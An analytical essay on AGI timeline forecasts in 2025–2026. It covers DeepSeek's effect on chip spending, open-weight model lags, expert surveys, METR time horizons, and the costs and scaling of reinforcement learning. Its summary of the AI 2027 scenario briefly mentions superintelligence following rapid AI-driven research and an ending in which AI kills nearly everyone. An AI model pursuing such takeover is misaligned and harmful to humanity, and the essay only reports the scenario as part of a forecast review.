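A similar argument applies to training. An article on the law and policy site Just Security describes a "performance effect", in which companies with large clusters use better methods to build more powerful models on the same chips. This is Amodei's point about savings, and it matters more for timelines than Nadella's because a developer that keeps its compute budget and adopts DeepSeek's methods increases its effective compute by the full multiplier, which brings AGI closer.

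User demand affects the date less directly. It brings in revenue that can pay for the next model, but serving users takes up chips that the developer could have used to train that model.

### Easy copying: fewer investors or more competitors

A commenter on *The Game Board has been Flipped* thought DeepSeek would probably delay AGI, and compared AI developers with drug companies. If a rival could copy any new drug and give it away, nobody would make the massive investment needed to develop a better one. By the same logic, investors would stop funding new models once they saw how easily competitors could reproduce them.

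The commenter also rejected the Jevons argument, saying that AI made too many mistakes for people to use it more, and that they had barely noticed a tenfold price cut. The commenter expected cheaper AI only to start a price war and leave less money for research.

LintzA drew the opposite conclusion from the same ease of copying. DeepSeek had explained its method, so any company with a good base model could now add reasoning for little extra money, and all of them would improve at once. LintzA had previously heard that the United States was about two years ahead of China, and now put the lead at roughly three to twelve months. With a lead that short, an American company would not have time to slow down and work on safety before a Chinese one caught up.

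Copying helps the followers and reduces what the leader earns from being first. The first AGI will probably come from a leading company, so the effect of copying on timelines depends on how the leaders respond. They might invest less because they expect lower profits, or more because they fear being overtaken.

### Spending on chips since the crash

The leaders and their suppliers invested far more. Nvidia's revenue rose from $35.1 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2024, before DeepSeek was widely known, to $57.0 billion a year later, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia reports record revenue* (2025). In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 it was $115.8 billion, 3.3 times the level of two years before. Annual growth rose from 62% in the first year to 103% in the second.

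Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* attributes $107.6 billion of the 2026 figure to data centres. Nvidia had also committed to $390 billion of purchases from its suppliers, up from $119 billion six months earlier.

These figures show that the fear behind the crash was wrong, at least for the following two years. Every major developer could read DeepSeek's papers and adopt its methods, yet together they still bought more chips. They evidently did not believe large compute budgets had become unnecessary.

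But they could be wrong about that. Their spending reflects what they expect to be profitable, and many of the chips are used to answer users' questions instead of training new models. It doesn't show how much compute AGI requires, and neither does Amodei's claim that AGI would take millions of chips. At an illustrative $50,000 per chip, including networking, Nvidia's data centre sales in that quarter come to about two million chips. The industry as a whole therefore has the hardware he described, but nobody will know whether AGI needs that much until somebody builds it. His predicted window for AGI runs to the end of 2027.

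Nadella's prediction came true, although perhaps not for his reason. AI did become much cheaper. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports a finding by Mozilla, which makes Firefox and advocates open models, that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years. But models also became far more capable over the same period, and reasoning models began to use many more tokens per question. Either change would have raised demand for chips even at constant prices. The same sales figures fit the commenter's view that people wanted better models more than cheaper ones. Isolating the Jevons effect would require knowing how many chips companies would have bought if prices had not fallen.

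Investors did not retreat in this period, despite predictions that they would. In the week of the crash, the press reported that the Japanese company SoftBank was seeking to invest up to $25 billion in OpenAI, at a valuation nearly double that of a few months earlier. Nvidia's later sales are slightly less direct evidence, because just over half of its data centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, which can pay for chips out of profits from other businesses. But sales to smaller AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other enterprises nearly tripled in the year to October 2026, and many of those buyers depend more on outside money.

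The drug comparison seems to fail because models go out of date so quickly. A copy of a good drug may work as well as the original for decades, but by the time a model has been copied, the original's developer is already selling a better one. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes closed models as continually making more valuable tasks possible, which keeps open models catching up.

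Customers have paid for that difference. Between May and September 2025, developers of closed models took 96% of the model revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can access hundreds of models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. By late 2025, open-weight models processed nearly a third of the tokens there. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, but this pattern is the reverse of what the commenter expected.

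A model that is free to download can also be expensive to run. The parameters of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends using at least 64 chips to serve it.

A weaker form of the investor argument could still be true. Investment might have grown even faster without cheap competitors, and investors could lose patience later.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

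Another test is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each open-weight model, he found when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. For R1, that date was 12 September 2024, 130 days before its release and the day OpenAI released o1-preview.

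On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may reach a given score privately well before they release a model, so Raschka can measure only the gap between released models.

Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the general lag at an average of four months for January to May 2026 and the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months that October. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute found a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

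The measured lag seems to depend heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers of open-weight models may be tuning them to the public tests, or the training data may include the questions. The three-month figure therefore probably understates how far open models lag in general ability.

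It is also unclear whether the gap has grown or shrunk since R1. The same analysis found that it was smallest around R1's release, and Mozilla found a gap close to zero in February 2025 that later widened to 3.3 percentage points. *How far behind is open-source AI?* instead shows a lag of almost ten months for V3, falling to between two and three and a half months in 2026. The findings differ partly because this last trend starts with V3, which was not a reasoning model and had a much larger gap than R1.

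On any of these measures, Amodei was only half right about the crossover point. Companies did move a large share of their compute into the later stages of training, which include reinforcement learning. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that this share rose from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026. But Amodei also expected that several companies would soon be unable to produce good reasoning models, and almost two years later Moonshot, Amazon and others were still only months behind.

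Such a short lag is surprising if the followers have much less compute. At Amodei's rate of fourfold improvement a year, matching a model takes about 70% of the original compute after three months and half after six. DeepSeek seems to have used far less. Pretraining V4-Pro took about a fiftieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a model from the previous year, yet by DeepSeek's own account V4-Pro was only months behind the best models. The comparison is loose because the V4-Pro figure excludes everything after pretraining. Public benchmarks may also make the lag look shorter than it is.

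Still, a difference that large suggests that catching up takes much less compute than leading. This supports part of the claim that big budgets had become unnecessary. If one company builds AGI, several others could probably build something close to it within a year. The difference is much weaker evidence that a cheap project could build AGI first, especially if followers save compute by distilling the leaders' more expensive models, which have to be built first.

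LintzA's estimate that China was three to twelve months behind has held up well, since most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese and nearly all the measured lags fall within that range. R1 also brought in more competitors. Understanding AI credits it with reviving open-weight development in China, and OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all released open-weight models later in 2025.

The lag between leaders and followers would stay the same if both doubled their pace, so it cannot show whether R1 sped up the race towards AGI. OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, four days after the crash, but had announced it in December, before R1 came out.

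The effect on politics may have been larger. Qian argues that many people in the United States are "still living in the DeepSeek shock" and believe China is about to catch up, although its models have stayed months behind. In Washington, several people told her they would be more comfortable with slowing AI development if the American lead were longer, but none had a clear answer when she asked how long it would have to be.

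## First half of 2025: reasoning models bring forecasts forward

### Three dates from before R1

In December 2024, the month before DeepSeek released R1, the research group AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey of AI researchers. It published the results in September 2026, and the Hungarian business news site Portfolio summarises them in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. After it removed those it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

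A survey like this can easily attract too many people who already have strong views about AGI, so AI Impacts pays respondents and keeps its invitation vague. The 2023 invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", according to the group's *FAQ*. The questions barely change between rounds, so the trend is probably more trustworthy than any single date.

The main question is when AI will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming nothing seriously disrupts science. AI Impacts asks some researchers for the year when the probability will reach a given level and others for the probability by a given year, because the choice affects the answers. In earlier rounds it fitted a curve to each researcher's answers and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

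That date was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, so the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, after ChatGPT appeared but before there were any reasoning models. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the December 2024 date was 2098, down from 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. The answers to the two questions were still 56 years apart, and AI Impacts cannot fully explain why.

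*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. Some of the known gaps in this sample would instead make its forecasts later. Leading AI companies publish less and less at the six venues, so the survey probably reached too few of their staff, who tend to expect AGI sooner. In 2023, researchers whose first degree was from Asia also expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than others, and were less likely to reply.

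Forecasters on Metaculus already expected AGI much sooner, with a median of July 2031 at the start of 2025, according to 80,000 Hours. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) collected predictions from 421 people for *AI 2025 Forecasts*, recruiting them largely through their own mailing list and networks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the typical respondent, in simplified terms, as a junior AI professional who expects high-level machine intelligence by 2040 and thinks the consequences might be horrible, a combination fairly common among people who work on AI safety. The 2040 date is close to AI Impacts' 2042, but the survey's question was easier to satisfy because it covered only cognitive tasks, while AI Impacts' also covers physical work.

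### What the heads of the companies said

In early January 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI," but he didn't say when it would be built. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and is usually more cautious, said that month that AGI was probably three to five years away, down from his estimate of about ten years the previous autumn. Amodei's date of 2026 or 2027 was earlier than Hassabis's.

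All three run companies that need enormous amounts of money, and investors pay more for a share of something they expect soon, so the dates are weak evidence. The change in Hassabis's answer is slightly more informative, because he had the same incentive in the autumn.

### Were o1 and o3 the cause, or DeepSeek?

Altman made his statement about two weeks before R1's release, so R1 could not have prompted it. OpenAI had released the full version of o1 and announced o3 in December 2024.

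The survey by Binksmith and colleagues comes closest to a natural experiment, because OpenAI announced o3 midway through it. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. One question was about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. The best published score was 2% when the survey opened. Binksmith and colleagues put o3's score at about 24%, already above the median that earlier respondents had predicted for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement generally predicted faster progress, both on FrontierMath and on the other benchmarks.

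R1 cannot have caused that difference. But different people answered earlier and later, so some of the difference may come from who replied at each point. DeepSeek also released V3 six days after the o3 announcement, which could have influenced a few of the later answers. The forecasts were of benchmark scores, which people can revise without changing their date for AGI. FrontierMath is a slightly awkward example because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems.

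Most forecasters who explained their reasoning in writing gave DeepSeek little credit for the shift to earlier forecasts. Looking back on the year, 80,000 Hours attributes the shift to o1 and o3 and does not mention DeepSeek. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the organisation, thought DeepSeek's efficiency was roughly on trend, but he was surprised that a Chinese company was so close to the frontier. Amodei's view was much the same.

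The shift toward earlier forecasts clearly began without DeepSeek, but R1 could plausibly have added to it. OpenAI had kept its method secret, and R1-Zero showed that a simple version of it worked. Anyone who had suspected that o1 depended on a trick that would be hard to repeat now had good reason to expect faster progress. R1 also added to the evidence from o1 and o3 that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason, so its effect is hard to distinguish from a delayed reaction to those models. Separating the two would require AGI dates from the same forecasters just before and just after 20 January. No one seems to have collected any, so the size of R1's effect is unknown.

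### METR's time horizons

In March 2025 METR, a research organisation in California that tests what AI systems can do, published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and it gave forecasters a trend line they could extend to predict a date.

Kwa and colleagues assembled about 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a few seconds. In a medium one, which takes nearly an hour, people work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program to do it. The longest take eight hours or more. The researchers paid people with relevant expertise to do most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. They estimated the times for the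 remaining tasks.

They then had 13 models attempt the tasks and fitted a curve for each model, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2 for any k, so the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person as long as its horizon, however long the model itself works.

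Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a horizon of just under an hour and succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. Those two points imply that k is close to 1. With h rounded to 60 minutes, the curve gives a success rate of 94% for a four-minute task and 20% for a four-hour one.

The last step was to plot each model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. Reaching an hour six years later took about eleven doublings, and the fitted line gives a doubling time of about seven months. A line fitted only to the models from 2024 and early 2025 gives about four months, but there were too few of them to be sure.

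To extend the line, take a month of full-time work, about 167 hours. A model with a one-hour horizon needs 7.4 doublings to get there, because 2^7.4 is about 169. Counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in late February 2025, the arrival date depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Horizon reaches one working month |
|---|---|
| 4 months | August 2027 |
| 7 months | June 2029 |
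| 12 months | July 2032 |

METR's own range, which allows for several kinds of uncertainty, ran from late 2028 to early 2031. Even if the true horizon in early 2025 was six minutes instead of an hour, that would add only 3.3 doublings, which at seven months each would delay the date by less than two years. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds two doublings, or 14 months.

### Tidy tasks and untidy jobs

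A model that can complete month-long programming tasks half the time is not obviously AGI. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, a computer can usually score the result, and nobody else is involved. Most jobs are different. A manager, for example, has to work out what the problem is and deal with colleagues who change their minds, and may not learn for a year whether a decision was right.

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make real work messy and counted how many each of their longer tasks had. The average was about three and the maximum was eight, while they thought that writing a good research paper would have at least nine. Models did worse on the messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict. But they had improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks, which suggests that messiness delays the trend without stopping it. The study contained no task as messy as a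 year of ordinary professional work, so it cannot show whether the pattern holds for work that messy.

Even within programming, the human times make the models look more capable than a comparison with experienced employees would. METR compared outside contractors with people who already maintained the software, and the contractors took five to eighteen times as long to fix the same faults. Measured against the maintainers, a one-hour horizon could mean only three to twelve minutes of work. Experienced employees are faster mostly because they know the particular job, and METR deliberately designed its tasks not to require that knowledge.

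### AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It was the most widely read forecast of the period, and it is written as a story that follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is a thinly disguised DeepSeek. DeepCent has less compute and catches up partly because Chinese agents steal one of OpenBrain's models.

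In the story, AI speeds up AI research. By early 2026, OpenBrain's models help its staff improve their methods 50% faster than they could alone. In March 2027 the company has an AI that programs better than any human. It runs 200,000 copies, but methods improve only four times as fast as they would with humans alone, because programming is just one part of research. By September a stronger model does the research itself, and methods improve about 50 times as fast. The speedup would be greater if the researchers didn't have to wait for compute to run their experiments. Superintelligence follows within months, and the story then splits into two endings, including one in which AI kills nearly everyone.

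These factors apply only to better methods, which the scenario treats as the source of about half of AI progress. If the other half, from compute, continues at its usual pace, then improving methods 50% faster makes AI progress as a whole only 25% faster, and improving them four times as fast makes it 2.5 times as fast. The scenario therefore depends on the very large factors of late 2027. It also depends on methods continuing to improve while compute grows far more slowly than they do, which nobody has observed.

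For the date of the superhuman programmer, the authors relied partly on METR's trend, but they gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling would take less time than the last. This assumption is powerful. If the first doubling takes seven months and each one after it takes 10% less, a working month arrives in April 2028 instead of June 2029. The doubling times also add up to a finite total:

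7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … = 7 / 0.1 = 70 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite at the end of 2030. In June 2025 a critic writing as titotal objected that there was little evidence for a curve of this kind, and that it reaches infinity within a few years from almost any starting point. The assumption is somewhat plausible, since a person who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, but METR's data were far too sparse to test whether the same is true of models.

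The title also misled many readers about what the authors expected. They chose 2027 because it seemed the single most likely year, but the long tail of later dates put their medians after it. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 at publication, and his co-authors' were somewhat later. 80,000 Hours notes that the authors expected the superhuman programmer about a year and a half later than in their story, which would be autumn 2028.

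### Todd: by 2030, or a slowdown

Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030*, from March 2025, doesn't depend on a runaway process. He identified four things that were making AI better:

- larger base models;
- reinforcement learning that teaches them to reason;
- longer thinking time;
- "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps.

All four depend on more compute and more researchers, and Todd expected both to keep growing quickly until 2028 and perhaps until 2032. He projected that if benchmark trends continued until then, AI would surpass people at programming and scientific reasoning and complete projects lasting several weeks on its own. He left open whether to call this AGI, but it might be enough to speed up AI research, and then other science.

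After that the inputs run short, for the reasons 80,000 Hours gives for a slowdown in compute by about 2032. Todd concluded that the world would probably either have AGI by about 2030 or see progress slow considerably. He took seriously the possibility that models would remain bad at long, vague projects that require a lot of background knowledge, in which case they would stay useful tools.

This reasoning helps explain why modest news can move forecasts so much. If, for illustration, the chance of AGI were 15% a year from 2025 through 2029 and 3% a year afterwards, the median date would be spring 2029. If the 15% were 10% instead, AGI would probably not arrive during the period of fast growth, and the median would be mid-2035. A forecaster who became slightly more hopeful about reasoning models in early 2025 could therefore have moved their median about six years earlier.

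Some readers compared this with the companies' own revenue projections. OpenAI reportedly projected around $100 billion to $120 billion for 2029, less than half of what Microsoft already earned in a year, and Anthropic expected $34.5 billion in 2027. These figures seem low for companies that expect to be selling a replacement for most office work. Todd replied that revenue would lag well behind ability, since a company might first use its best AI for its own research, and that OpenAI may have thought investors would not believe a higher number. The first point is reasonable, but the second is less convincing because it relies on the companies being frank about AGI while understating their sales forecasts.

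### Erdil and Besiroglu: about thirty years

In April 2025, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in an episode titled "AGI is still 30 years away". Both had worked at Epoch AI and knew the figures on compute and efficiency well. They had just co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they had no commercial reason to play AI down.

Erdil argued mainly from how much compute past advances had needed. Developers had multiplied training compute by something like a billion since the early 2010s, and this growth had produced a major new ability, such as playing games, using language or reasoning, roughly every three years. AI still lacked several abilities that a worker needs, including staying coherent over long projects and acting competently on its own. But compute could grow only another thousandfold or ten-thousandfold before it took up an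 implausible share of the economy. By this reasoning, the remaining growth would bring one or two more major abilities, and AGI might need many more.

At growth of 4.5-fold a year, a thousandfold increase takes about four and a half years and a ten-thousandfold increase about six. The slowdown would then come around 2030, almost exactly when Todd expects it. The two forecasts differ on how much AI will still lack at that point.

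Erdil also relied on Moravec's paradox, the observation that some tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. Evolution has hardly prepared people for mathematics, which is recent, so machines can overtake them at it quickly. Perception, movement and practical common sense took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and progress in reasoning may be a poor guide to how soon machines will acquire them.

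Besiroglu objected to the phrase "intelligence explosion", comparing it to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance, and none of them would have achieved much alone. He and Erdil similarly expected AI to transform the economy through many technologies spreading together, with far more chips and data than exist now. They argued that a laboratory full of brilliant AI researchers would soon run short of compute for experiments.

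The forecasts of 2030 and thirty years differ partly because they were for different events. Earlier in 2025, Erdil had given a median of about 35 years for economic growth to exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. AI could meet Todd's standard long before it produced that kind of growth. But definitions don't explain the whole gap, because Erdil guessed that Matthew Barnett, another Epoch researcher, would answer the same question with 15 or 20 years.

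Counting abilities is the weakest part of the case. Whether "acting on its own" is one missing ability or five is subjective, and METR's results suggest that it improves gradually with each model. Early results on computer use were also better than Moravec's paradox might suggest. OSWorld tests whether an AI can carry out everyday tasks on a computer, often by looking at the screen and clicking. At the end of 2024 the best system completed 24.5% of them, compared with 72.4% for computer science students. Respondents to Binksmith and colleagues' survey expected most of that gap to close within a year, and by April 2025 the best score had risen about halfway to their median forecast.

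## Second half of 2025: the cost of reasoning and later forecasts

The Metaculus median for AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 in January 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. The expected wait grew from six and a half years to almost eight.

Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, two long-standing sceptics, by contrast shortened their timelines. They had thought that AI able to replace a human worker was decades away, but now put it at about ten years. Measured progress had not slowed either. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was in line with the recent trend on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, although many commentators called it a failure.

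80,000 Hours suggests, without much confidence, that forecasters instead doubted that the pace could last. The main doubts were about the cost of reasoning models. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, made the most detailed case for these doubts.

### Longer thinking and who pays for it

Reasoning models reason better than ordinary ones and also think for longer, which raises the cost of answering each question. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tried to work out how much each of these contributes to their better performance.

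Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base model. On three benchmarks, each doubling of the newer model's thinking added roughly the same number of points. He used this trend to estimate what the newer model would score if it wrote no more than the older one. The difference between that estimate and the older model's score is the gain from better reasoning, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer thinking.

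| Benchmark | Better reasoning (points) | Longer thinking (points) | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the newer model wrote up to 30 times as much as the older one, so each answer cost up to 30 times as much. Two Epoch AI researchers had earlier tested the newer model with its thinking switched off and estimated that about half the gain came from better reasoning and half from longer answers. But even with thinking off, the newer model wrote about twice as much as the older one, so their method counted some of the benefit of longer answers as better reasoning.

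Ord's evidence comes from one pair of models, and his percentages are easy to misread. Longer thinking helped only because reinforcement learning had taught the model to use it, as with R1. Letting the older Claude write 30 times as much would probably have produced far less than 82% of the gain.

Several AI researchers made a related objection to 80,000 Hours. They argued that RL's main contribution is to let models do tasks they previously couldn't do at all. However long older models were allowed to think, they failed at almost every programming task that would take a person more than about ten minutes, while newer ones can often do tasks that take people hours. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, makes the same point about many of METR's tasks, but accepts that newer models need long outputs to do them, so users still pay a lot. For AGI timelines,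 what models can do probably matters more than the cost, since a company would pay a great deal for the first system that could do its research.

80,000 Hours reports that an hour of an AI agent's work had in some cases come to cost hundreds of dollars, about as much as hiring a software engineer. If METR's time horizons were growing only because developers spent more on each task, the growth would have to slow once AI cost more than people.

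*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, objects that longer tasks need more computing, just as they take people longer. It therefore measures AI's cost as a fraction of the human cost. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour, one model does a one-hour task for $10, and its successor does an eight-hour task for $80. The successor's task costs eight times as much, but both models cost a tenth as much as the person, so AI is no closer to being too expensive to use.

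When Redwood Research counted only results below a given fraction of human cost, time horizons still doubled about every three months, even at the strictest limits. AI may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of the same length, which would make these results look stronger than they are. Even so, they suggest that rising spending relative to human wages did not drive the trend.

### How much a model learns from one attempt

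Ord also argued that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to train. In a widely circulated estimate, he suggested that it might be only one-millionth as efficient as pretraining. He explains the figure in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) by counting bits of information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

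In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes

log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits

which is roughly the most a model can learn from one token. It normally learns less, because it can already guess a lot. Knowing how common each token is reduces the figure to about 11 bits. Once training is well under way and the model can also use the preceding text, Ord estimates that about 3 bits remain.

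In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens before it gets any feedback, and then it learns only whether it succeeded. If its chance of success was p, the result provides

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

This is 1 bit when p is 50% and less for any other value. At 90% it is 0.47 bits, because success was already likely.

DeepSeek's R1 generated about 12,000 tokens for each AIME problem. Ord takes 10,000 as a typical length, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, a thirty-thousandth of the 3 bits per token from pretraining. For the longest tasks, he uses METR's tests of o3, which allowed about 16 million tokens per task, including input. He guesses that o3 generated about a million. One bit per million tokens is about a three-millionth of the pretraining figure, and Ord describes the ratio as on the order of a millionth.

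The famous number therefore applies only to training on very long tasks, and it depends on a guess about their length. As Ord makes clear, it is also an upper limit on information, not a measurement of learning. Developers can provide more than one bit by giving partial credit. Information also varies in value, since it is almost always useful to know whether a solution worked and hardly ever useful to know the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web forum.

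The number of bits a model receives in training is evidently a poor guide to how much it improves at the tasks it practises. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts provided at most about 5.3 million bits on whether its answers were correct, which is less than a megabyte. At 3 bits per token, V3's pretraining provided about 44 trillion bits, or roughly 300,000 times as many per chip hour. Yet R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold with under 4% of the chip hours used for pretraining.

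### The returns on more reinforcement learning

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, used test scores instead of bits. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's AIME score. In one, a hundredfold increase in thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases:

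equivalent increase in thinking ≈ √(increase in RL compute)

By this rule, using 10,000 times as much RL compute has the same effect as 100 times as much thinking, and using ten times as much has the same effect as about three times as much thinking. OpenAI's later results roughly fit it. In a chart covering o1 and o3, the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. o3, trained with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, could match o1's results with about a third of the tokens.

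Ord then estimated what it would take to repeat one of the great jumps of the pretraining era. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Earlier studies suggest that 1,000 times as much thinking has a similar effect, and by the square-root rule this equals a millionfold increase in RL compute. (The match with his one-millionth figure is a coincidence, since that one comes from counting bits.)

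Developers had so far got these gains with little extra compute because they started with so little RL. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises total training compute by only 9%. If it uses as much as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total 5.5-fold. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4's RL compute had reached the level of its pretraining compute in July 2025. Ord thought the other large companies were close behind, with perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability to come. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), a version of the essay for an internet forum, he concluded that this "lengthens timelines".

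Epoch AI replied that the data were thin, since Ord had read slopes off a few points on a company's charts for models from the earliest days of the method. OpenAI then had little reason to make RL efficient because it was a small part of total costs. In one study of much smaller models, a different training method gave more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used. Doubling the slope in Ord's calculation would cut the 10,000-fold increase to a hundredfold one, so his conclusion is very sensitive to progress in methods that outsiders cannot see. 80,000 Hours presents this as a criticism of the one-millionth estimate, but that estimate doesn't depend on the charts.

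Ord's point about the budget is harder to answer. If the later stages of training take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute by late 2026, as SemiAnalysis projected, that share can't double again. Reinforcement learning could then grow only about as fast as total compute.

AI companies had faced falling returns before. According to 80,000 Hours, when the returns from pretraining fell, they scaled up training on human feedback, which made models more helpful, and then turned to reasoning. Nobody could know in 2025 whether they would find something else to scale, but anyone who expected them to had less reason to move their AGI forecast to a later date.

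### What a fixed level of performance costs

Ord's argument about running costs concerned the best models at the time of their release. Epoch AI pointed out that the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year, so a high price is temporary. Costs fall as newer models often reason more concisely, smaller models learn from larger ones by distillation, and chips deliver more computation per dollar.

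In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, is a more dramatic example. The solver has to work out each puzzle's rule from a few examples, and most of the puzzles are easy for people. In late 2024 OpenAI passed the test with a model that cost about $4,500 per question. According to 80,000 Hours, the model wrote notes the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. A year later OpenAI got the same performance for $11 per question, about 400 times less.

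This example is probably not typical, because OpenAI spent an extraordinary amount on the first result. The starting figure is also uncertain. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, put it at about $3,000, which would make the fall about 270-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues made a more systematic measurement. They used the Internet Archive to recover the per-token prices that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had listed for providers from April 2024 to November 2025. They then multiplied each model's lowest price by the number of tokens the model had used when Epoch AI tested it on GPQA Diamond, AIME-style mathematics and SWE-bench Verified. GPQA had the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models, while SWE-bench had only 21 prices.

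To represent what a customer looking for good value would buy, they removed any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. They then fitted an equation to the rest:

log(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

The logit, ln(Y / (1 − Y)) for a score of Y, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where further changes are harder. The coefficient c measures how the price changes over time for models with the same score. That price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA, 11.7 on AIME and 4.7 on SWE-bench. The SWE-bench estimate is so uncertain that the price may not have fallen.

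Prices can fall because technology improves or because competition forces companies to accept lower profits. To separate the two, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any provider can run, so that none can charge much more than the cost of the computing. Their prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA. Chips of a given performance also got about 30% cheaper each year, so the researchers divided by 1/0.7, or about 1.43:

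4.6 / 1.43 ≈ 3.2

The same calculation gives 3.3 for AIME. Gundlach and colleagues attribute this roughly threefold yearly saving to better algorithms, including better training data and distillation. The saving is in the cost of running models, so it may differ from the gain in training efficiency.

The threefold figure is fairly uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval for GPQA of about 1.5 to 6.8. The figure also depends on looking only at the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the GPQA price fell just 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper chips alone would explain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the developers of many of these models had other aims, such as speed, and did not try to minimise the cost of a test score.

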